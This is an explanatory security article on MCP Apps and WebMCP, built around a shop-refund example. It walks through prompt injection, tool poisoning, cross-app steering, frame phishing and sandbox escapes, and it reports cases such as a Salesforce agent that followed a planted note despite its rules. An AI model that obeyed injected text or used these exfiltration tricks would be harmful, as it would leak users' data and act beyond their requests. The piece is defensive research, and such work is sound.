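Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Overview* presents the strict default as a way to stop data from reaching undeclared servers. The default can't keep data from the app's own developer, because the frame can include any data it has in a tool call to the app's server. Data can also leave through any domain listed in `resourceDomains`, since an image request can carry data in its URL. According to OpenAI's *Security & Privacy*, a page that the app embeds in another frame follows its own policy rather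 than the app's.

The default policy also permits inline scripts. If the shop's form inserted delivery notes as raw HTML, a script hidden in them could run and request a refund. The form should display the notes as plain text.

A server can declare its domains in its list of resources and again when it delivers the HTML, and the second declaration takes precedence. A host that reviews only the first could therefore load a page with wider access than the one it approved.

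### A click on "Refund £38"

With the two tools above, the refund goes through these steps:

1. The manager asks to refund order 4417. The model calls `show_refund_form`, and the shop's server returns the order details.
2. The host loads the frame, which sends a `ui/initialize` request. The host replies with settings such as language and color theme, then passes on the tool's input and result.
3. The manager clicks "Refund £38", and the frame's script uses `postMessage` to send a `tools/call` request for `refund_order`, in the usual JSON-RPC format.
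4. The outer frame relays the message. The host checks that interfaces may call `refund_order` and that the tool belongs to the server that supplied this frame. It may also ask the manager to approve the call.
5. The host's MCP client sends the call to the shop with the manager's OAuth token, as it would for any remote tool.
6. The shop checks the token and the amount, then issues the refund. The result returns through the host to the frame.

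The frame never receives the token or the admin site's cookie. The shop uses the token to identify the user's account, but it relies on the host to check that the request came from the shop's frame.

The model's context includes the call in step 1 but may not include the click. Under the specification, the result goes back to the frame, and the host doesn't have to pass it to the model. If the manager later asked whether the refund had gone through, the model might not have the information to answer. The form can prevent this by sending `ui/update-model-context`, which adds a note to the model's context for later turns.

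Hosts also differ in which parts of an ordinary tool result they show the model. Salomon and colleagues describe the `structuredContent` field as interface data that stays out of the model's context. OpenAI's *Reference* says ChatGPT's model reads that field word for word, and that only `_meta` is hidden. A developer who follows the specification and puts a customer's address in `structuredContent` would therefore expose it to ChatGPT's model.

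### Who asks the manager

The Model Context Protocol project said in its preview of the July revision that every action started from an interface goes through "the same audit and consent path as a direct tool call." The extension's specification is weaker, because it makes further approval optional for the host ("MAY"). Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the revision as a whole moves security duties from the protocol to endpoints and developers, and consent for MCP Apps fits that description.

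The click in step 3 is weak evidence of consent. The host receives only a message from the frame, and a script could send the same message without a click. A dishonest shop would gain little from this, because it can already run its own refund code. The danger is greater when someone else's script gets into an honest shop's frame through unsanitized delivery notes or a hacked library.

ChatGPT can ask for approval outside the frame, and it withholds the tool's arguments from the interface until the user approves. OpenAI requires tools to carry labels such as `destructiveHint`, but these affect only how ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, presents the call.

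OpenAI's payment sheet, in private beta for selected marketplaces, separates the two roles more clearly. The app's frame displays the items and total, then triggers ChatGPT's own payment sheet. ChatGPT sends the resulting payment token to the seller's MCP server, which makes the charge. OpenAI tells developers never to trust a total calculated only in the frame. The same advice applies to refunds, so the shop's server should compare the £38 with its own record of the order.

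### A frame that imitates the chat

A malicious app could display a message that the manager's session has expired and ask for a password. The browser's address bar would still show the chat application's address, so checking it wouldn't expose the deception. The frame could then send the password to the app's server in an ordinary tool call, which the content security policy doesn't restrict.

Salomon and colleagues advise hosts to mark the boundaries of these frames clearly. But the specification lets a server request a frame without a border, and lets the frame ask to fill the window. The host can refuse both requests. If the host drew a border that the app couldn't remove and showed the app's name outside the frame, the manager would be more likely to spot a fake sign-in box.

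### Text that one app leaves for another

A frame can also add text to the conversation. `ui/message` posts a message that the model answers, and `ui/update-model-context` adds text for the model to use later. The specification gives messages from the frame the role "user" and tells the host to preserve that role, so the model may treat an app's words as the user's. The host does not have to ask for consent to a message or display a context update.

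Wang and colleagues tested what a malicious app could do with the older equivalent in ChatGPT, `sendFollowUpMessage`. They built an attractions finder and a hotel-booking app and connected both to their own accounts. When the user asked about Tokyo, the attractions app returned a real list but also instructed the model to search for hotels in Osaka. The model later sent the booking app the wrong city. In a second attack, the malicious app got the model to use the booking app when the user hadn't asked for hotels.

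Both attacks worked on all six ChatGPT models tested, though GPT-5.2 Thinking needed different wording. The researchers don't give success rates, so it's unclear how reliable the attacks were. They also didn't submit the malicious app to OpenAI's review. They argue that review would offer limited protection, because an app can fetch its message text from its own server after approval.

The malicious app had no permission to call the booking app's tools, but the model could call both apps' tools. In the shop's case, an app that prints shipping labels could give the model an instruction to use order 4418 whenever the manager mentions 4417. With `refund_order` restricted to the shop's interface, the model could open the form for the wrong order but couldn't issue the refund, and the manager might notice the order number before clicking.

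Wang and colleagues also found two undocumented parameters that made the attack stronger. One gave the app's message the priority of a system instruction, and the other hid it from the user. None of the third-party apps whose code they analyzed used either parameter. The researchers reported the problem to OpenAI on 9 March 2026, and OpenAI classed it as outside its bounty program. Both parameters still worked in May.

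Hidden messages may have since become harder to send. In *Ui/message host implementation changed from window.openai.sendFollowUpMessage*, a July thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer complains that messages sent through the new method now appear in the chat. This is inconvenient when an app sends the model a long list of answers to summarize, but it lets the user see what the app wrote. It is unclear from the thread whether the old parameters still work.

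Removing `sendFollowUpMessage` would break some legitimate apps, since 75 of the 888 in ChatGPT's directory used it in May. It also wouldn't stop an app from putting instructions in its tool descriptions. Wang and colleagues recommend removing the undocumented parameters, labelling each message with the app that sent it, and asking the user before one app's text triggers a call to another app. In the longer term, they want each app to have its own context. They studied only ChatGPT, so the evidence for other hosts is mainly design documents.

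### Messages from the wrong sender

In October, researchers at the security company Parameter found that a sandboxed frame could take over a user's ChatGPT session. *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) traces the flaw to MathLive, a library that ChatGPT loaded to display interactive graphs. MathLive added a listener to the main ChatGPT page for messages about its on-screen keyboard. The listener didn't check who had sent the messages, and they could supply HTML for the keyboard's layout.

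The attackers' frame used this to make the main page create another iframe with ChatGPT's own origin and no sandbox. ChatGPT's content security policy blocked inline scripts there but allowed scripts from YouTube, and one YouTube address returned part of the request as a working script. The researchers could then read private conversations and act as the user.

The first working version used a ChatGPT app to send the messages, so the victim would have had to connect or use it. A later version used ChatGPT's HTML Preview feature in a shared conversation and only required the victim to open the link. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 26 October. In *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, Willison (2026) considers the $5,000 bounty rather low for such a serious problem.

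The original frame stayed isolated throughout the attack, which worked because a trusted page accepted the frame's message. A host therefore has to secure every message listener on that page, including those that outside libraries add. Checking the sender would have stopped this attack at the first step, and would also have stopped ShadowPrompt.

Apps also need to check who sent the messages they receive. The specification's sample code accepts any message in the expected format, while OpenAI's sample first confirms that the message came from the parent window. Without that check, a hostile frame that could reach the refund form might send it a false result, and the manager might see "Refunded £38" when the shop had paid nothing.

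Duggan (2026) reports another flaw in HTML Preview in *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup*. The security company Check Point used a popup to escape the preview's sandbox, which meant chat data could leak even in Lockdown Mode, a setting with extra restrictions. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September, and Check Point confirmed the fix. HTML Preview is separate from MCP Apps, but A2UI's settings also allow popups. MCP Apps gives frames a safer alternative, `ui/open-link`, which sends the host a request to open an address. The host can then show the manager where the link leads or refuse to open it.

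## What can go wrong when the connection is secure but the content is hostile?

Checking who sent a message would have stopped several of the attacks described so far. But a genuine sender can pass on text that someone else wrote. Suppose the assistant looks up order 4417 on the shop's real server, over HTTPS and with a valid OAuth token. The reply includes the delivery note, in which the customer has asked the assistant to refund three older orders as well. The connection has worked correctly, and this is what it proves:

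| Text the model reads | Who wrote it | What the connection proves |
|---|---|---|
| "Refund order 4417" | The manager | It came from the manager's signed-in session. |
| The description of `refund_order` | The shop's developer | It came from the shop's server. |
| The order total, £38 | The shop's software | It came from the shop's server. |
| The delivery note | The customer | It came from the shop's server. |

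The secure connection provides the same proof for the customer's note as for the order total. Encryption stops anyone from altering the reply on the way, so the instruction in the customer's note also arrives intact.

### Hostile definitions and hostile results

Google's (2026) guidance for developers whose agents use WebMCP distinguishes two ways that hostile text can reach a model. An attacker can put it in the name, description or parameters of a malicious tool, or in the results of a legitimate one.

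Security researchers call the first method tool poisoning. *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* (Willison, 2025) gives a simplified version of an example from the security company Invariant Labs. A tool that adds two numbers has an extra text field, and the tool's description includes instructions for the model to read a private file and put the contents in that field. The attacker receives the file's contents when the model calls the tool, while the user sees a sum.

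The delivery note is an example of the second method. The security company Reco tried a very similar attack on a Salesforce sales agent running Claude Fable 5. It planted a fake internal note in a customer record, telling the agent to look up an unrelated company's deals. The agent had standing instructions to treat such fields as data and flag any instructions in them, but it ran the query anyway. A clear instruction to the model is therefore not enough to prevent such attacks, though one successful run doesn't show how often they would work.

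The two methods need different defences. A client receives a tool's definition before the tool runs, so it can show the definition to the user and keep a copy to check for later changes. A server can change a description after the user has approved it, and Willison recommends that clients alert users when this happens. Results are new on every call, so nobody can review them in advance. The shop can't stop accepting delivery notes, but it can leave them out of what the refund tool returns, because an assistant doesn't need delivery instructions to refund £38.

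### When one server steers calls to another

MCP keeps servers separate, but the host's model reads all their tool definitions together, so a tool description from one server can influence how the model uses another server's tools.

Invariant Labs demonstrated this with a server that gave an assistant access to WhatsApp. As Willison describes it, the researchers connected a second server with a tool that offered a fact of the day. The second server later changed the tool's description, adding instructions for the model to replace the recipient of WhatsApp messages with the attacker's number and include the user's earlier messages. The malicious server never contacted the WhatsApp server, which received an ordinary call from an authorized client.

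In the shop's case, a server that prints shipping labels could claim in its description that `refund_order` takes amounts in pence. The model might then send 3800 instead of 38. The shop's server would accept the manager's token but should reject the amount because it exceeds the order total. It would have more trouble detecting a call that named the wrong order with a plausible amount. The manager can reduce the risk by disconnecting servers that a task doesn't need.

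### Tools that ask for too much

A tool can collect personal data without any hidden instruction by listing the data as inputs. In the November 2025 slides that W3C hosts, Victor Huang of Microsoft compares two versions of a tool that searches for dresses. One takes size and price as inputs, and the other also takes age, location and whether the user is pregnant. An agent that has this information may fill it in to be helpful, and the site could use it to build a profile of someone who never signed in.

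The call may be accurate and the site may really use the answers to choose dresses, so a filter that looks for malicious instructions won't find any. Google instead advises agents to put personal information in a call only when the tool strictly needs it. That need is easy to judge for a refund, but a dress shop could make a reasonable case for asking about pregnancy, so the user should decide whether to answer.

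The same slides describe a tool called `finalizeCart`, a name that could mean displaying the cart or buying what is in it. The slides note that this isn't really a security problem because there is no attacker, but an unwanted purchase costs the user the same whether the tool's name was deceptive or just vague.

### How seven MCP clients handled hostile definitions

In March 2026, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, published a comparison of seven MCP clients. They had tested them in November 2025 by connecting each one to a malicious server on a local machine and making an innocent request, such as adding two numbers. They tried four kinds of hostile tool:

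- one that asked the model to read private files and pass on their contents
- one that claimed top priority so that it could log every other tool call
- one that asked for a link with a hidden destination
- one that asked the model to download and run a script

"Partial" in their results means that the attack ran with warnings or limits.

| Client | Reading files | Logging calls | Disguised link | Remote script |
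|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |

Sixteen of the 28 results were safe, seven partial and five unsafe. Some of the safe results had little to do with deliberate defences. Gemini CLI and Claude Code passed the link test because they run in a terminal, where the researchers found that a tool couldn't produce such a link. In the script test, Cursor and Cline ran the download when someone explicitly told them to, so these failures don't show that a hidden instruction alone would have worked.

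Huang and colleagues' experiment can't establish their claim that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, because the model varied too. Gemini CLI used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Langflow used Claude Opus 4, and Cursor chose among several models. Much of the protection came from the model. The file-reading attack failed in Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue because Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to carry it out, and five of the seven clients didn't check tool descriptions.

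The table is a poor guide to which client to use today, because it gives one verdict for each combination rather than a success rate, and every client tested is now a year old. The finding about unchecked descriptions is more useful, since a client that leaves all the checking to its model becomes less safe whenever the user switches to a weaker model.

### Fixed rules

Defences either use ordinary code, which always gives the same answer for the same input, or use a model to make a judgment.

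The simplest fixed rule limits how much text a tool can return. Google recommends that agents reject any result over a set length, since longer text gives an attacker more room and may push earlier instructions out of the model's working memory. Chrome for Developers advises sites to keep each result under 1,500 characters, parameter descriptions under 150 and names under 30. These limits stop an attacker from flooding the model, but the attacker can still ask for three more refunds in a short note.

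A second rule restricts which sites a task can involve. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Agent Origin Sets, Google's design for its Gemini agent. For each task, Chrome keeps two lists of origins. The agent can read pages from the first list, and it can read, click and type on pages from the second. If a page contains a frame, such as an advertisement, from an origin on neither list, Chrome doesn't send the frame's contents to the model.

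For the refund, the lists might look like this:

| Origin | Can the agent read it? | Can the agent act on it? |
|---|---|---|
| `https://admin.shop.example` | Yes | Yes |
| `https://help.payments.example` | Yes | No |
| The manager's email | No | No |
| Advertising frames | No | No |

Before the agent opens a site that isn't on a list, a separate component decides whether the site is relevant to the task. This component never sees web content, so a hostile page can't directly influence it. Chrome also restricts web addresses written by the model to known public ones, because the model could otherwise leak private data by opening an address that contains it.

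These lists restore some of the separation between sites that is lost when an agent can access every tab. A note in order 4417 could no longer send the agent to the manager's inbox. But the delivery note and the three older orders are all on the admin site, so the lists don't prevent the extra refunds. They also allow data to move between sites that a task involves. If the manager asked the assistant to email the customer about the refund, the email site would have to be on the second list.

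The enforcement is fixed, but a model decides which sites go on the lists, so a poor decision can still admit the wrong site. Parker says that Google's first version left out part of the full design and kept only the list of sites where the agent could act.

The remaining fixed rule is to ask the user before certain actions. Chrome's agent asks before it opens a site on a list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical services, and before it signs in with a saved password. It also tries to pause before purchases, payments and messages. These actions are harder to recognise than a site's address, and Parker acknowledges that Google is still working on edge cases.

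### Defences that use a model

Developers can mark untrusted text as content the model should not follow, a technique called spotlighting. Google compares two versions. The agent's software can put the text between markers, which adds little length but fails if the attacker guesses the closing marker and writes it into the text. Or it can convert the text to Base64, which stops the attacker from faking a marker but makes the text about 33% longer, because Base64 turns every three bytes into four characters.

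Both versions show the model where the customer's note begins and ends. The model still has to read the note and may follow instructions in it, as Reco's agent did with a field it had recognized as data. Marking shouldn't depend on the tool's `untrustedContentHint`, since a hostile site would leave that off. Google's sample instructions treat every WebMCP result as untrusted.

A classifier is a model trained to recognise injected instructions. Google suggests scanning tool descriptions before any tool runs and scanning results before the agent sees them. If the classifier finds an injection in a result, the agent gets an error instead. This could cause problems for the shop, because a false alarm would stop the assistant from reading a legitimate order, and a customer could trigger a real alarm on purpose to hide an order from it.

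The third defence checks the agent's actions before it takes them. Chrome's version, which Parker calls the User Alignment Critic, is a separate Gemini model that assesses whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content. If it rejects an action, the main model can try another plan. After repeated rejections, the agent can hand control back to the user.

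The critic works well in the delivery note example. The manager asked for a refund on order 4417, so a call to refund order 4391 is plainly outside the request, however persuasive the customer's reasons were. The critic works less well when the request is vague. If the manager says "deal with today's refunds", the critic may have no basis for rejecting order 4391. If the manager asks for a refund without giving the amount, a critic that can't see the order page can't tell whether £38 is right.

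WebMCP makes it harder to keep web content away from the critic because, under Google's guidance, the critic compares the request with the tool's name and arguments. The page chooses the tool's name, and the main model may have copied an argument from hostile text. In tests of WebMCP-Phalanx, attackers got past an inspecting model by moving their instruction into the tool's name.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, describes an "auto mode" that combines probes, which inspect tool results before the model acts on them, with a classifier that then blocks dangerous calls. An attack has to get past both, which is harder than getting past either one, though text that fools one might be more likely than other text to fool the other.

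### How often injections still succeed

The same system card gives detailed results for browser agents, which Anthropic tested in 110 environments it had built. The model always encountered an attack, either in a screenshot or in the text of a page. Anthropic attempted each attack ten times and used a program to check whether it succeeded. The models ran inside Cowork, in Anthropic's desktop app.

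| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Environments affected | Successful attempts, auto mode | Environments affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% | 1 of 110 |

Cowork always runs the probes, so no user has the configuration without safeguards. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and says all were in low-severity scenarios.

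These are good results, but a real attacker might do better, because Anthropic's red team developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and reused them unchanged on the newer ones. Even where no attack succeeded, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.7% of environments at the 95% confidence level, assuming the 110 environments were a random sample of possible attacks.

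When Anthropic's filters for cyberattacks or biology stop a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened in about 120 attempts (11%), which accounted for 20 of the 29 successful attacks. About one in six of these attempts succeeded, compared with fewer than one in a hundred when Fable 5.1 answered. The filtered attempts may have contained harder attacks, which could explain part of the difference, but the filters still seem to have made attacks through hostile content more likely to succeed.

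The closest thing to a comparison between companies is a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, reported in the same card. Across its 37 scenarios, attackers succeeded within 15 tries 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company. Most others were between 24% and 53%. The benchmark covers coding, tool use and operating a computer's screen, but it has no separate browser category. Gray Swan tested Claude without its injection safeguards and apparently tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have had safeguards of their own.

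Google also measures how often attacks divert Chrome's agent on automatically generated malicious sites. Parker says engineers use these rates to catch changes that make the agent less safe, but doesn't publish them. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

Even figures for a single model vary widely with the test:

- **The task.** VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a coding test, but 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when the model operated a screen.
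- **The attacker.** Gray Swan's older automated attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts on Fable 5.1 in 40 coding scenarios. A newer attacker, trained for longer, succeeded in 56.87% on the same scenarios.
- **The test set.** In July, The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 within 15 tries on Gray Swan's benchmark. By September, after Gray Swan had added new scenarios and attacks, the figure was 4.8%.

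A browser agent's 2.64% and another model's 9.2% therefore don't show which is safer for issuing refunds.

### What a 1% success rate means

An earlier version of Anthropic's Chrome extension had an attack success rate of about 1%, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes as a meaningful risk rather than a solved problem. Suppose that each hostile page has a 1% chance of misleading the agent, and that the outcome on one page doesn't affect the others. The chance that an agent gets through 100 such pages safely is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The chance that at least one attack succeeds is:

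```text
1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63
```

At 0.1% per page, the same calculation gives about 10%.

The assumption of independence is doubtful when the attacks resemble one another. If Fable 5.1's 29 failures in the browser test had been independent, they would have affected about 26 of the 110 environments, but they affected only 10. Some attacks worked repeatedly, while most never worked. VentureBeat's figures for Opus 4.6 show the same pattern. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one success in 200 attempts would be practically certain, but the measured rate was 78.6%. The 63% estimate therefore fits 100 pages by unrelated attackers better than 100 copies of one attack, which might nearly all fail or nearly all succeed.

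An ordinary user may take a long time to encounter 100 hostile pages, but an attacker can reach many users at once. Anthropic's example is one email sent to a thousand inboxes. With a 1% success rate, the attacker could expect about ten victims on average, even if the outcomes are correlated.

### What an approval prompt should show

If the other defences fail, the manager may still be able to refuse the call. For the refund, a good prompt might look like this:

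```text
Example Assistant wants to issue a refund

Site     admin.shop.example
Order    4417
Amount   £38.00
Sends    order number, amount

[Cancel]   [Refund £38.00]
```

Ordinary code should take the order number and amount from the call itself, because a misled model writing the summary could describe a refund of £3,800 as one of £38. The "Sends" line would show if a tool had requested more personal data than it needed.

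The approval prompt also has to show every value in full. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the attacker's instructions put a long run of spaces before the stolen messages. Willison says Cursor hid its horizontal scrollbar by default, so the approval box seemed to contain only a short greeting. Huang and colleagues rated only Cline highly for displaying parameters, but they say that it too required sideways scrolling. Wrapping long values onto new lines would fix this. Users still couldn't read data that the model had encoded, so a client could also warn them about any unusually long value.

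The browser or the MCP client should display the prompt, because a page could misstate the details, and scripts on the page may be able to click the prompt's buttons, as earlier attacks on extensions showed. But the browser may still have to rely on the page for some details. In the WebMCP version of the refund, for example, the order number comes from the page rather than from the agent's call.

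An honest shop could use WebMCP's proposed `requestUserInteraction()` to ask the user to confirm the £38 payment. But the tool is already running by then and the page has received the agent's inputs, so the method can't protect personal data from the site that requested it. If the browser prompts the user before the call, it can protect both the money and the data.

### When to ask

By default, Google treats a tool as changing something unless its description or label says otherwise. This works for honest sites, but a hostile site can avoid the confirmation prompt by falsely labeling its tool as read-only.

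Even an accurate read-only label can mislead. The dress search with a pregnancy field only reads the shop's catalogue, but an agent that fills in the field tells the shop whether the user is pregnant. A safer rule would use labels mainly to add confirmation prompts. The agent would always ask the user before making a call that the site marked as consequential. It would skip the prompt for a read-only tool only if the user already trusted the site and the call contained no personal data.

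If an assistant asks for approval of everything, people may start to approve requests without reading them, which is called approval fatigue. The evidence about it is weak. Huang and colleagues assume in their threat model that users tend to approve calls without careful inspection, but they didn't test this on anyone. They mention an earlier study of attacks on MCP with 20 participants, too few to estimate precisely how often people would catch a bad call. Anthropic's browser results measure the model and its automatic safeguards, so they don't show how many attacks a person would have noticed.

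Auto mode, which Anthropic has made the default in Claude Code, partly addresses this problem by having a classifier check each call. Fatigue doesn't affect a classifier, and in the browser test the classifier and the probes together stopped nearly everything. But a classifier has no way to detect that the manager promised a customer £20 rather than £38, so some decisions still need a person.

A manager with forty refunds to process would probably do better to review them all carefully once than to approve each one in a hurry. The client could show a list of the orders and amounts with a total, and ordinary code could then block any refund that wasn't on the approved list. The list should come from the shop's own refund queue, because a list the assistant compiled after reading the delivery notes might already include the customer's three extra refunds.
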